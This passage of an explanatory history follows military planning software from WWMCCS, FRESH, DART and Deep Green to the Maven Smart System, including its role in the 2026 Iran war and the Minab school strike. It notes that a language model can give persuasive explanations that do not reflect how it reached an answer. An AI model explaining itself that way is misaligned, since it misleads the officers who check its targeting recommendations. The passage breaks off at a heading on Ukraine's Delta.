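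War also made the decisions easier. In early 2003 the Army had a date by which the invasion force had to be ready, and it could accept having only enough sets for commanders. It made a similar choice after studying the war in Ukraine, when it adopted a temporary measure called C2 Fix. This used radios, antennas and mapping software that were mostly already on sale. The Army began testing them in 2024 and by 2026 had equipped three divisions and part of a fourth. Its deadline for the full network is 2032.

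However, these tools took years to develop, and they spread quickly only once engineers had mostly finished them. Six years passed between the Army's 1997 exercise and the invasion, and American work on the radio terminals behind Link 16 had begun in the mid-1970s, some twenty years before the F-15 trial. The comparison also favours tools because people remember the ones that soldiers kept. The Stryker brigade took a set of command systems to Iraq, and Army analysts found serious faults in most of those they examined, apart from the satellite link.

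Architectures do not always fail. The Air Force finished one, SAGE, though late and on a smaller scale than planned. SAGE had a single service in charge, one main task and almost unlimited money at the start. Future Combat Systems also had a single service in charge, so rivalry between services cannot explain its collapse. Its technology was less mature, and the Army kept changing what it wanted. Much of the technology for CJADC2, by contrast, exists, but the Pentagon describes CJADC2 as a set of connected capabilities and not as one programme, so no particular delivery would complete it. A forecaster can date the arrival of individual parts, but no agreed event would count as the adoption of the whole.

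### Later, and under other names

Supporters of the doctrine can reply that it succeeded, but later than they hoped. Shared digital maps are now normal in American headquarters, and fighter pilots expect a data link. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a battle-management system, to deliver CJADC2. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an article in the military magazine The Watch, treats CJADC2 as a cornerstone of American work with allies. Few of Cebrowski's successors use his term, but most would accept his view that a force should share its data.

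The reply is largely right about the shared picture, but this is a modest claim, since Fighter Command had shown the value of a shared picture in 1940 and NTDS had done so again off Vietnam. Cebrowski and Garstka also expected the picture to change who makes decisions, so that units would coordinate themselves from below, and they expected the resulting speed to break an enemy's will to fight. Iraq's army did collapse within weeks in 2003, but the war went on for years against insurgents who gave the network few targets to display.

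The evidence for self-coordination is still thin. It is mainly the F-15 pilots' accounts of their tactics and scattered reports, such as those from Vietnam, where admirals who could see the shared picture interfered less with their ships. The same picture can also help a headquarters exert more control. The Joint Fires Network gives commands a common view of targets and tools to coordinate strikes across services and with allies, so it most directly helps the staffs that Cebrowski wanted units to depend on less.

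## Planning software that staffs used or abandoned, 1960s to 2010s

Most of the systems described so far reached the forces meant to use them, which is one reason historians still write about them. Software for planning staffs has a poorer record. Two US Army specialists, Thom Hawkins and Alexander Kott, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the United States had been trying for over thirty years to build intelligent tools for commanders, "with relatively little success". Four of the five cases in this section came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

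| System | Job | First use by a headquarters | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide Military Command and Control System | Link national leaders to forces around the world | 1960s | Replaced in 1996 |
| Strategic Computing's battle-management projects | Schedule ships; plan naval and land battles | 1986 | Programme closed in 1993 |
| DART | Check whether transport could deliver a force on time | Winter of 1990 to 1991 | Its developer still supplies similar software |
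| Command Post of the Future | Let separate headquarters work on one map | 2004, in Iraq | Replaced by a newer Army system around 2020 |
| Deep Green | Simulate possible futures for a brigade commander | None | Work had stopped by the early 2010s |

### The Worldwide Military Command and Control System

The Worldwide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS (pronounced "wimex"), dates from the early 1960s and consisted of sensors, command posts, computers and the communications between them. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1979) describes the system's purpose as giving the president and the defense secretary warning of an attack and a means to assign missions to American forces.

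The computers were the weakest part of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System. According to GAO's *Problems Associated With the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (1979), 158 different computer systems at 81 places ran 30 kinds of general-purpose software in the 1960s. The auditors found little or no improvement by 1979. Nobody had properly defined what information commanders needed, and planning and management were split among too many offices. The Pentagon wanted more than $140 million for the computers in 1980, but its spending was spread across so many headings that the auditors could not work out the total. In December 1979 they recommended that Congress consider withholding the money. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1980) reports that the computers' supplier generally agreed with their findings.

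Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, recounts that in the late 1970s the Pentagon invited about 30 academics, including anthropologists and mathematicians, to suggest improvements to the system. He argues that the official goals were too vague to test. Everyone wanted a "survivable" system, for example, but officials disagreed about which parts had to work after a nuclear attack and which only in peacetime. In the 2020s, auditors made much the same complaint about CJADC2, the Pentagon's effort to connect its command-and-control systems.

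Although WWMCCS was widely considered a failure, it was widely used and stayed in service for some three decades because commands had no other way to exchange deployment plans worldwide. The next two tools took data from it.

### Expert systems at Pearl Harbor

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year, roughly billion-dollar programme to advance machine intelligence, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. One of its three planned applications was battle management, which DARPA split into one tool each for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, aircraft carriers and the Army. All three tools used expert systems, which are programs that apply rules spelled out by specialists, often in "if this, then that" form.

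The fleet's first tool was the Force Requirements Expert System, or FRESH. It monitored ships' readiness, suggested replacements for ships that broke down, and helped draw up schedules. The developers installed it in June 1986 in a room near the headquarters' operations centre, where it received the same data as the staff. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* counts the naval projects as a success and reports that work that used to take 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes.

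Sherwood, a naval officer who visited the headquarters, gave a less favourable account in *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)* (1988). The paper found that operational use of FRESH was still "very limited". Its main daily use was to list ships whose readiness had fallen below a threshold. The list did not give the reason, so the staff had to find out whether a ship had a broken engine or had only missed some training. To produce a five-year schedule, FRESH needed quarterly schedules that the staff had spent weeks or months preparing by hand. It also assumed that escorts would always deploy with the same carrier, although they need maintenance at different times.

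Much of the trouble came from the data. FRESH treated every ship in a class as having the same equipment as the first. The Navy's parts centre estimated that five years after construction of a new class began, later ships shared at most half their equipment with the first. A replacement ship that looked suitable on the screen might therefore lack the necessary equipment.

Sherwood's criticisms are credible because he liked the system and wanted the Atlantic Fleet to have it. He was most impressed by its answers to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if a particular cruiser could not sail. He also saw it cut the time for updates from hours to minutes, which fits the time savings in the later account. FRESH did fast calculations for staff officers who already had a schedule, but it was poor at producing one.

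The carrier tool went to sea in 1986 as a prototype that could not yet keep up with events. Most of its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearance, so they worked with invented data and delivered a new version twice a year. The Army tool made less progress. *AirLand Battle Management Program decision aids for battle management planning* (Wedlake and Hirschberg, 1991) still describes it as a prototype demonstration, seven years after work on FRESH began.

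### DART and the move to the Gulf

In August 1990 the United States began moving a large army to Saudi Arabia. The plan for the move was a database listing every unit and load of supplies, with origins, destinations and dates. Planners at Transportation Command had to check whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that creating or changing such a database often took longer than the crisis it was for. Changing the plan after a simulation and running the simulation again could take days.

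DART let a planner correct a deployment plan and test it at one workstation. The planner imported the plan's database from WWMCCS, looked at the movements on a map, and corrected mistakes. A transport model then combined the database with the number and capacity of ships and aircraft and the limits of each port. Graphs showed how much would have arrived by each date and where cargo would pile up. The planner could change the plan and run the model again within minutes.

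A simplified example shows why 1990 computers could handle this kind of scheduling. Suppose a force needs 60,000 tons of equipment by day 30. The ships take two days to load and 18 to sail, so they arrive on day 20. If the port can unload 5,000 tons a day, unloading takes 12 days and finishes on day 32, two days late. The planner can then try a second port or an earlier sailing. A real plan has thousands of loads competing for the same ships, but a program can work through them one by one, so doubling the loads roughly doubles the work. Finding the best possible schedule would be far harder, but DART's users needed only one that worked, and they could check any doubtful date by hand. Ships also have known speeds, and no enemy was attacking them in this deployment.

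DARPA proposed the DART project in May 1990. Transportation Command wrote down its requirements in October and November, while programmers were building the tool, and the first user manual is dated 16 November. Transportation Command and the American headquarters in Europe used DART that winter. The developers then met officials for progress reviews about every two weeks. DART went from proposal to wartime use in under a year, which few military systems have done.

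DART is famous as a success for AI. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) cites a US Commerce Department report for the claim that DART's use in the Gulf had repaid thirty years of government spending on AI research. The claim is possible but looks generous when roughly checked against the cost of the airlift. According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, a typical mission cost $280,000 and more than 25,000 had been flown by August 1991, which comes to about $7 billion. Saving one per cent of that would have covered the $66 million that Tate gives for DARPA's whole planning initiative from 1989 to 1998. Recovering the billion dollars spent on Strategic Computing alone would have required saving about 14 per cent. Savings on sea transport could have helped, but DART was not ready until three months into the deployment.

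It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI. Berliner and colleagues list DART's major benefits as faster workstations, a design open to other software, a graphical interface, linked planning functions and a modern database. Planners had lacked computing that was already ordinary in business. A second tool, for scheduling aircraft and crews, also reached the airlift's planners within three months. DART's developer, BBN, now belongs to RTX, which says BBN's transport-feasibility software is a program of record at Transportation Command.

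### Command Post of the Future

DARPA began developing Command Post of the Future in the late 1990s. The software let officers in different headquarters talk, draw and move units on a shared map, and see what the others were working on. The 1st Cavalry Division took it to Baghdad in 2004, where commanders could hold a briefing without driving across the city. The Army then took over the software and spread it to many other headquarters.

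The project had also explored AI, but Hawkins and Kott write that it "eventually failed to include AI capabilities", so only its display and collaboration tools spread. Officers could judge a shared map by looking at it, and could stop using it for one task while keeping it for another. By the measures used here, the system reached wide regular use for showing information but never for making recommendations. This was a common outcome. Hawkins and Kott say the Army's later tools mostly collect and display information, sparing staffs some manual labour but doing little of the analysis.

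### Deep Green

Deep Green was DARPA's attempt to add recommendations to displays of this kind. Colonel John Surdu led the program, which was under way by April 2008. Its total cost is uncertain, but USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) puts one research institute's share at $5.9 million. According to AFCEA, the software was to run inside Command Post of the Future and Blue Force Tracker and warn commanders about the indirect effects of their actions, such as blocking their own supplies by blowing up a bridge.

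With Deep Green, the commander would sketch a plan on a map, and one part of the software would turn the sketch into instructions for a simulator called Blitzkrieg. Blitzkrieg would combine the commander's options with the enemy's to produce a branching set of possible futures. A third part, Crystal Ball, would follow the real operation through reports from other command systems. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, Crystal Ball would update the likelihood of each future, drop the unlikely ones, and prompt the commander for more options where the plan seemed to be going wrong.

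The number of possible futures grows much faster than the number of loads in a transport plan. If each side has three options at every decision, each decision has nine combinations, and six decisions produce 9 to the power of 6, or 531,441, futures. At one second per simulation, one computer would need about six days to run them all. If each combination can also turn out in two ways by chance, there are 34 million futures, and the same computer would need more than a year. Three options are also very few, since DARPA wanted the system to cover "the full spectrum of joint and combined arms capabilities" open to a brigade, according to the call for proposals quoted in Really Rocket Science's *Darpa Goes “Deep Green”*.

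Discarding unlikely futures makes the problem smaller, but it helps only if the estimates of likelihood are good. A surprise attack is one the defender thought unlikely, so a program that discards unlikely futures may discard the one that matters most. Errors also build up, because a simulator that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will get all six right only 53 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent. DART's users could compare a predicted arrival with the actual one, but a commander sees only one future happen, which is little evidence of whether the other half a million were realistic.

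Deep Green also had few willing users. DARPA conceded in its plans for the program that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", but it still intended to fund research on generating them. No brigade ever used the complete system. DARPA's reasons for stopping are less certain than the reasons the task was hard.

### Comparing the five cases

Three features could explain why staffs used some of these tools: a narrow task, developers who worked beside the users, and output that a planner could check. DART had all three. Officers could use Command Post of the Future for almost anything, so a narrow task was not essential for a display. FRESH had a fairly narrow task, developers close at hand and new software every 45 to 90 days, but bad data still held it back. Checkable output is the feature that DART and Command Post of the Future most clearly share,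 and Deep Green most clearly lacked it.

Both also arrived during a war or a large deployment, when staffs urgently needed help and put up with unfinished software, whereas FRESH was tested in peacetime. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of good design from the effect of urgency.

The failures had different causes. Technology was the main obstacle for Deep Green. Poor management hurt WWMCCS more than technology did, and FRESH suffered more from weak data and a poor fit with how the staff made schedules. Another Strategic Computing project, a robot vehicle, failed partly for lack of sponsors. The Army had never asked for it, and DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, days after the official who championed it left.

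### What language models change

Language models remove several of these obstacles. Programmers no longer have to write thousands of rules by hand, and an officer can type an ordinary question instead of learning special commands. Hawkins and Kott complained that planning software lacked a digital version of military doctrine to use as rules, but a language model can read the manuals. It can also turn a rough plan into the detailed form a simulator needs, which was the job of Deep Green's first component.

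More computing power helps less with exploring possible futures. With nine combinations at each decision, a thousand times more power lets a program look only about three decisions further ahead. A good model may choose more plausible branches than older software did, but its choices still rest on little evidence about how a particular enemy will behave.

The data are still a problem too. Hawkins and Kott give the example of fuel in individual vehicles, which a planner may need to know but which often nobody has recorded, and no model can work it out from a manual. More data does not always help, either. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated the number of enemy dead because their superiors treated it as a measure of progress. Only 2 per cent of American commanders in one study thought it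 was a good measure, and software that ranks plans by such figures would repeat the mistake faster.

Language models may be harder to check than expert systems. Sherwood thought that no senior naval officer would accept a computer's recommendation without seeing how the computer had reached it. An expert system can list the rules it applied, but a language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not describe how it produced its answer. It can also draft plans faster than a staff can examine them. Experience may not solve this, since Hawkins and Kott expect inexperienced officers to accept a machine's advice more readily and experienced ones to reject it even when it would help.

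### How missing failures distort an average

Suppose ten projects start in the same year. Four reach most of their intended users, after 3, 5, 8 and 12 years, and the other six never do. A history of only the four successes gives an average adoption time of seven years. A forecaster using that average will expect a new project to be adopted in about seven years, although it will more probably never be adopted. By year eight, three of the four successes have been adopted, but they make up only 30% of the projects started.

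The failed projects have no adoption date, so they cannot be included in the average. Using the year of cancellation instead would make the average more misleading, since a project cancelled after two years would count as a quick adoption. A better measure is the share of all projects adopted by a given year. Averages for recent technology are also biased, because they leave out projects that will be adopted later. In year six, the average for the ten projects would include only the two fastest successes and come to four years.

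A list of failures can also mislead. Hawkins and Kott name eight programmes to illustrate how little had worked, but leave out DART. A fair sample has to come from a list drawn up before the results were known. Strategic Computing's original plan provides a small list of this kind. Its three applications became five projects: three battle-management tools, a robot vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The two naval battle-management tools reached working officers by 1986, about three years after the programme began. The Army tool was still a prototype in 1991, the vehicle had been cancelled, and the pilot's assistant never entered service.

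## Maven and AI in US command posts, 2017 to 2026

The Maven Smart System is software that combines military intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and proposes ways to strike them. American headquarters used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and by September more than 100,000 people were using it, according to the Pentagon. The Army had first tried it only six years earlier. Every major American command now has Maven, whereas Deep Green never reached a brigade. It is less clear how much officers depend on Maven's recommendations and how carefully they check them.

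### From detection to strike

Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS. Computer-vision algorithms, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures, search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then checks each box.

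If the label is right, the analyst turns the detection into a target with a few clicks. The software lists the aircraft, ships or batteries that could hit it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and later checks the damage on new images. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that before Maven, staffs did this with eight or nine separate systems and moved the data between them by hand.

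In Maven, analysts must validate the labels, a user must choose the weapon, and the software passes the request up the chain of command for approval. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). By the definitions used earlier, Maven makes recommendations, and nobody has delegated strikes to it. However, an approval in the system does not show how closely the officer looked at the evidence.

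### What the language models added

In November 2024 Palantir, the company that builds Maven, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. An officer could then question the system in ordinary English, have it summarise intelligence reports and ask it to draft courses of action. A former technology chief of Maven said that language models could also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask for a list of targets such as radar stations, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

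Maven's language models also have uses further from combat, such as helping staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Users can build their own software agents for routine tasks without writing code.

An unnamed official told Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had then made it another five times faster, for a combined fiftyfold increase. CSIS repeats these figures without explaining how they were measured.

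### Google, Palantir and the 18th Airborne Corps

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. A small team under Marine Colonel Drew Cukor wanted algorithms to search the footage and alert a person when something appeared. Google was an early partner, but more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter that said "Google should not be in the business of war", as quoted by Democracy Now!. Google withdrew in 2018, and Palantir soon replaced it.

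The early algorithms made many mistakes. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which older versions of Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the system had reduced harm to civilians.

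Cukor wanted to connect intelligence to the units that fire, and he found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. The corps first tested the Smart System in August 2020, and the test went badly. The corps kept trying in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Engineers sat beside the soldiers, and the developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. By 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting.

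Like the planners who used DART in 1990, the corps had developers nearby and could check the system's output. An analyst can look inside a yellow box and see whether it contains a launcher. Some soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people in the corps could match a team of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She concludes that the corps equalled the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. But she does not say how many targets either cell handled, or how long they took.

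The two numbers may not count the same thing. The 20 are the people in the corps' cell, while Probasco describes the 2,000 as staff from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted". At least 21 companies helped build the software, and their engineers are not among the 20. The corps was also in an exercise, with no enemy trying to hide from it or jam its communications.

A large saving is still plausible. Cukor has said that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If the software took over all the gathering, each analyst would have about 33 times as long for analysis, which is less than a hundredfold increase.

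Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The contract and the September deadline

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for Maven, worth up to $480 million. It initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces by region or type of mission. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By early 2026 all 11 commands had licences.

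On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. That status gives Maven steadier funding and a single office responsible for it. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that his memo contained almost two dozen instructions. The memo also let officials change the timetable if a step would interrupt delivery to users.

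It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Eight days beforehand, senior officials discussed Maven's growth at a conference, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. In November the Pentagon renamed the office in charge of Maven the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America. A delay would probably have had little effect on use because the existing contract already paid for licences.

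### Counting the users

Almost every figure for Maven's spread comes from the Pentagon or Palantir.

| Date | Users | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 20,000 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran part of Maven |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, speaking in September |
| May 2026 | Over 50,000 | Stanley, in written testimony to Congress |
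| About May 2026 | Roughly 80,000 | CSIS, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that users double every six months |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol |

The user figures are not fully consistent. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the number of users had grown fourfold. If there were 50,000 in January, fourfold growth would have produced 200,000, so he was probably counting something else, such as users in one command or on one day. CSIS's estimate was well above Stanley's figure for about the same time, though "over 50,000" could cover a wide range. Officials also do not say how often a person must log in to count as a user.

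The number of accounts is likely to keep rising. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that from 1 October everyone in the covered Marine commands, at any level, could get an account on each network they are cleared to use. Each command must also name someone to lead the system's introduction.

If Maven's intended users are the combatant commands, it reached most of them in under six years from its first test, including about two years when it was mainly one corps' project. But Stanley told Congress that the question now was how to reach over three million users, and Maven has reached about 3 per cent of that number.

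### Thirteen thousand targets

On the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The second comparison suggests a much smaller improvement, and it is easier to interpret because its baseline is an actual campaign.

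The White House reported on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the first day's rate. Stanley has cited the total several times as evidence of what Maven can do.

Many of the targets struck on the first day were probably already on file, so the number struck does not show how many Maven found. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that AI mostly helps the military identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from a list that American planners have built up over decades. Maven's main contribution may have been to rank the targets and match them with weapons, which would still save a great deal of staff work.

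Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports a Pentagon spokesperson's figures for wartime use. Use of Maven rose 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, rose 4,425 per cent, to about 45 times its earlier level. Daily use reached about 20 billion tokens at one point.

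Since overall use less than doubled, most of that jump must have come from heavier use of language models rather than from new users. Divided among 50,000 people, 20 billion tokens would be 400,000 each, more than Breaking Defense's figure of up to 250,000 a day for a heavy civilian user. Software agents can use many tokens reading whole archives, though an officer may see only a one-page summary. The increase therefore reflects more computing but doesn't show how many decisions relied on the results.

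Greater speed has not won the war. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven could help a staff strike targets faster, but it was not designed to judge whether striking more of them would end the war.

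### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American missile strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, including scores of young children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media, as relayed by Egypt Independent, reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults.

Outdated intelligence was fairly clearly part of the cause. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which American forces were attacking. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that Central Command officers worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noted the changes at the site in 2019, but according to The Decoder, the people choosing targets never saw the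 note.

AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that partly blamed AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the review's list of causes as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of those causes.

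According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. According to the same summary, the analyst's note was in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

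These accounts are compatible. Some people had failed to update the data, and others may have trusted the software to catch the lapse. If so, trusting it was an error of omission. The crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* had similarly assumed in 2024 that their data link was working.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but we still don't know how much that person relied on the software. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

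Military lawyers and other reviewers should have examined a planned target like the one at Minab before the strike. A few more minutes might have saved the aircraft in the Patriot shootings of 2003, but more time at Minab would have helped only if the reviewers had checked sources other than the faulty database.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could work well, because software can compare thousands of old records with recent images, which people rarely have time to do. But it also adds another system whose lack of warnings staff may take to mean that nothing is wrong.

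### How far staffs depend on it

There is good evidence that Maven has reached the stage of regular use. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that all the combatant commands use it, and quotes Stanley's claim that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. European Command is developing Maven to replace its common operating picture. If staffs can no longer use the old systems, they have reached the stage of reliance, but Stanley does not name the systems or say when they were shut down. The Minab reports suggest that some staff at Central Command were relying on Maven to check intelligence, a job Palantir says is not its responsibility.

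Critics fear that approval is turning into a formality. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, told a newspaper that people might rely on what the machine tells them. No published figures show how often officers reject Maven's proposals or how long they spend on each one, so it is impossible to say how common such reliance is. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's public demonstration had led people to conclude, wrongly, that AI was running the war.

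Figures for AI use across the Pentagon mostly describe office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said 80,000 staff used commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, calculates that the June figure is about 43 per cent of the department's 3.5 million people. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time and would once have taken 200.

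The main tool for this work is GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Stanley told Congress in May that it had 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one user in forty. Mistakes in this work are usually easier to correct than mistakes in targeting.

### Thirty days to deploy a model

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that required it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive the department's own rules on testing, contracts and hiring, but not legal requirements. On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which repeated the 30-day rule and called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also required AI to be reliable and controllable, but according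 to Kane and Chaudhry, it named no office to ensure this and provided no money to do so.

The Pentagon has struggled to meet such deadlines. Its strategy set up priority efforts called pace-setting projects, including drone swarms and a simulator for developing new tactics, with first demonstrations due in July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' progress by mid-August. Stanley has said that it can take 18 months to go from inviting proposals to getting permission to run software on military networks. Adding a new model to a system that already has permission should be quicker, so the 30-day rule may be achievable for Maven but unrealistic for a new product.

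### Anthropic and its replacements

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to change its contract with Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. The existing terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Anthropic refused to drop those limits. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which obliged Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they used in that work. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results by about May.

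Claude was by then part of Maven, and Central Command used it in the war. Until that spring, Claude was the only advanced model available on the networks where Maven runs. Michael admitted the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said bringing another model onto classified networks took a lot of work. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies approved for its most classified networks from one to eight. It was unclear around that time which of their models, if any, would go into Maven.

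Palantir says its software works with many models, but a replacement for Claude may make different mistakes, and staff who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong will have to learn the new model's weaknesses. The order to remove Claude came from a dispute over contract terms. It had nothing to do with the system's performance, unlike the order that restricted Patriot crews in 2003.

### Computing power and data

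Language models need a lot of computing power, and the military cannot get all of it from ordinary suppliers. Mazol said the department is not allowed to train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres under a plan called AI Arsenal. The largest would draw more than 100 megawatts each, and the smallest would fit on a truck. Stanley estimates new centres normally take three to five years to build, so the Pentagon also plans to use existing commercial capacity where it can. He told a conference in May that his biggest fear was whether the department could keep up with demand, not the adversary.

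Data may hold Maven back more than computing power does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined two other uses for such software, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning each day's air missions, which now takes 72 hours. In both cases, they found getting the data was harder than writing the software. Individual units keep much of it in slides and spreadsheets of their own design. Bad data also hampered FRESH, the Navy's expert system, in the 1980s.

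### Faster fielding or testing first

Stanley argues that the military should move quickly because "the way we've always done it" is now the riskiest choice. He adds that the organisations that benefit most from AI are those that change how they work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want the military to use these tools in command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers hear what goes wrong. The 18th Airborne Corps's experience supports their view, since its poor first test led to a useful system within about two years.

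Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old rules but want the Pentagon to build up its ability to test models before deploying them. They argue that haste can slow adoption, because operators will work around a model if nobody knows how it fails. They cite an April 2025 benchmark in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but their argument that each new model needs its own tests does not depend on them.

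Others want limits after deployment as well. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account whenever a strike causes grave harm to civilians. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

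The disagreement is partly about how quickly users would notice a failure. Soldiers in the exercises could see when an algorithm was mislabelling objects, and the developers could then improve it. But the error in the Minab records had gone uncorrected for years, and testing only the model would not have revealed it. To find it, someone would have had to check the intelligence Maven was using against recent images of the site.

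## AI decision support in Ukraine, Israel, NATO and China

The United States was not the first country to bring AI into command, and some other armed forces have moved about as fast. Israel used computer-generated targets in combat in May 2021, nine months after an American corps first tested the Maven Smart System. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025, and five months later Ukraine ordered all its forces to use its own system, Delta. China's army has asked companies for thousands of AI products, but little public evidence shows which ones its commanders use.

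### Ukraine's Delta

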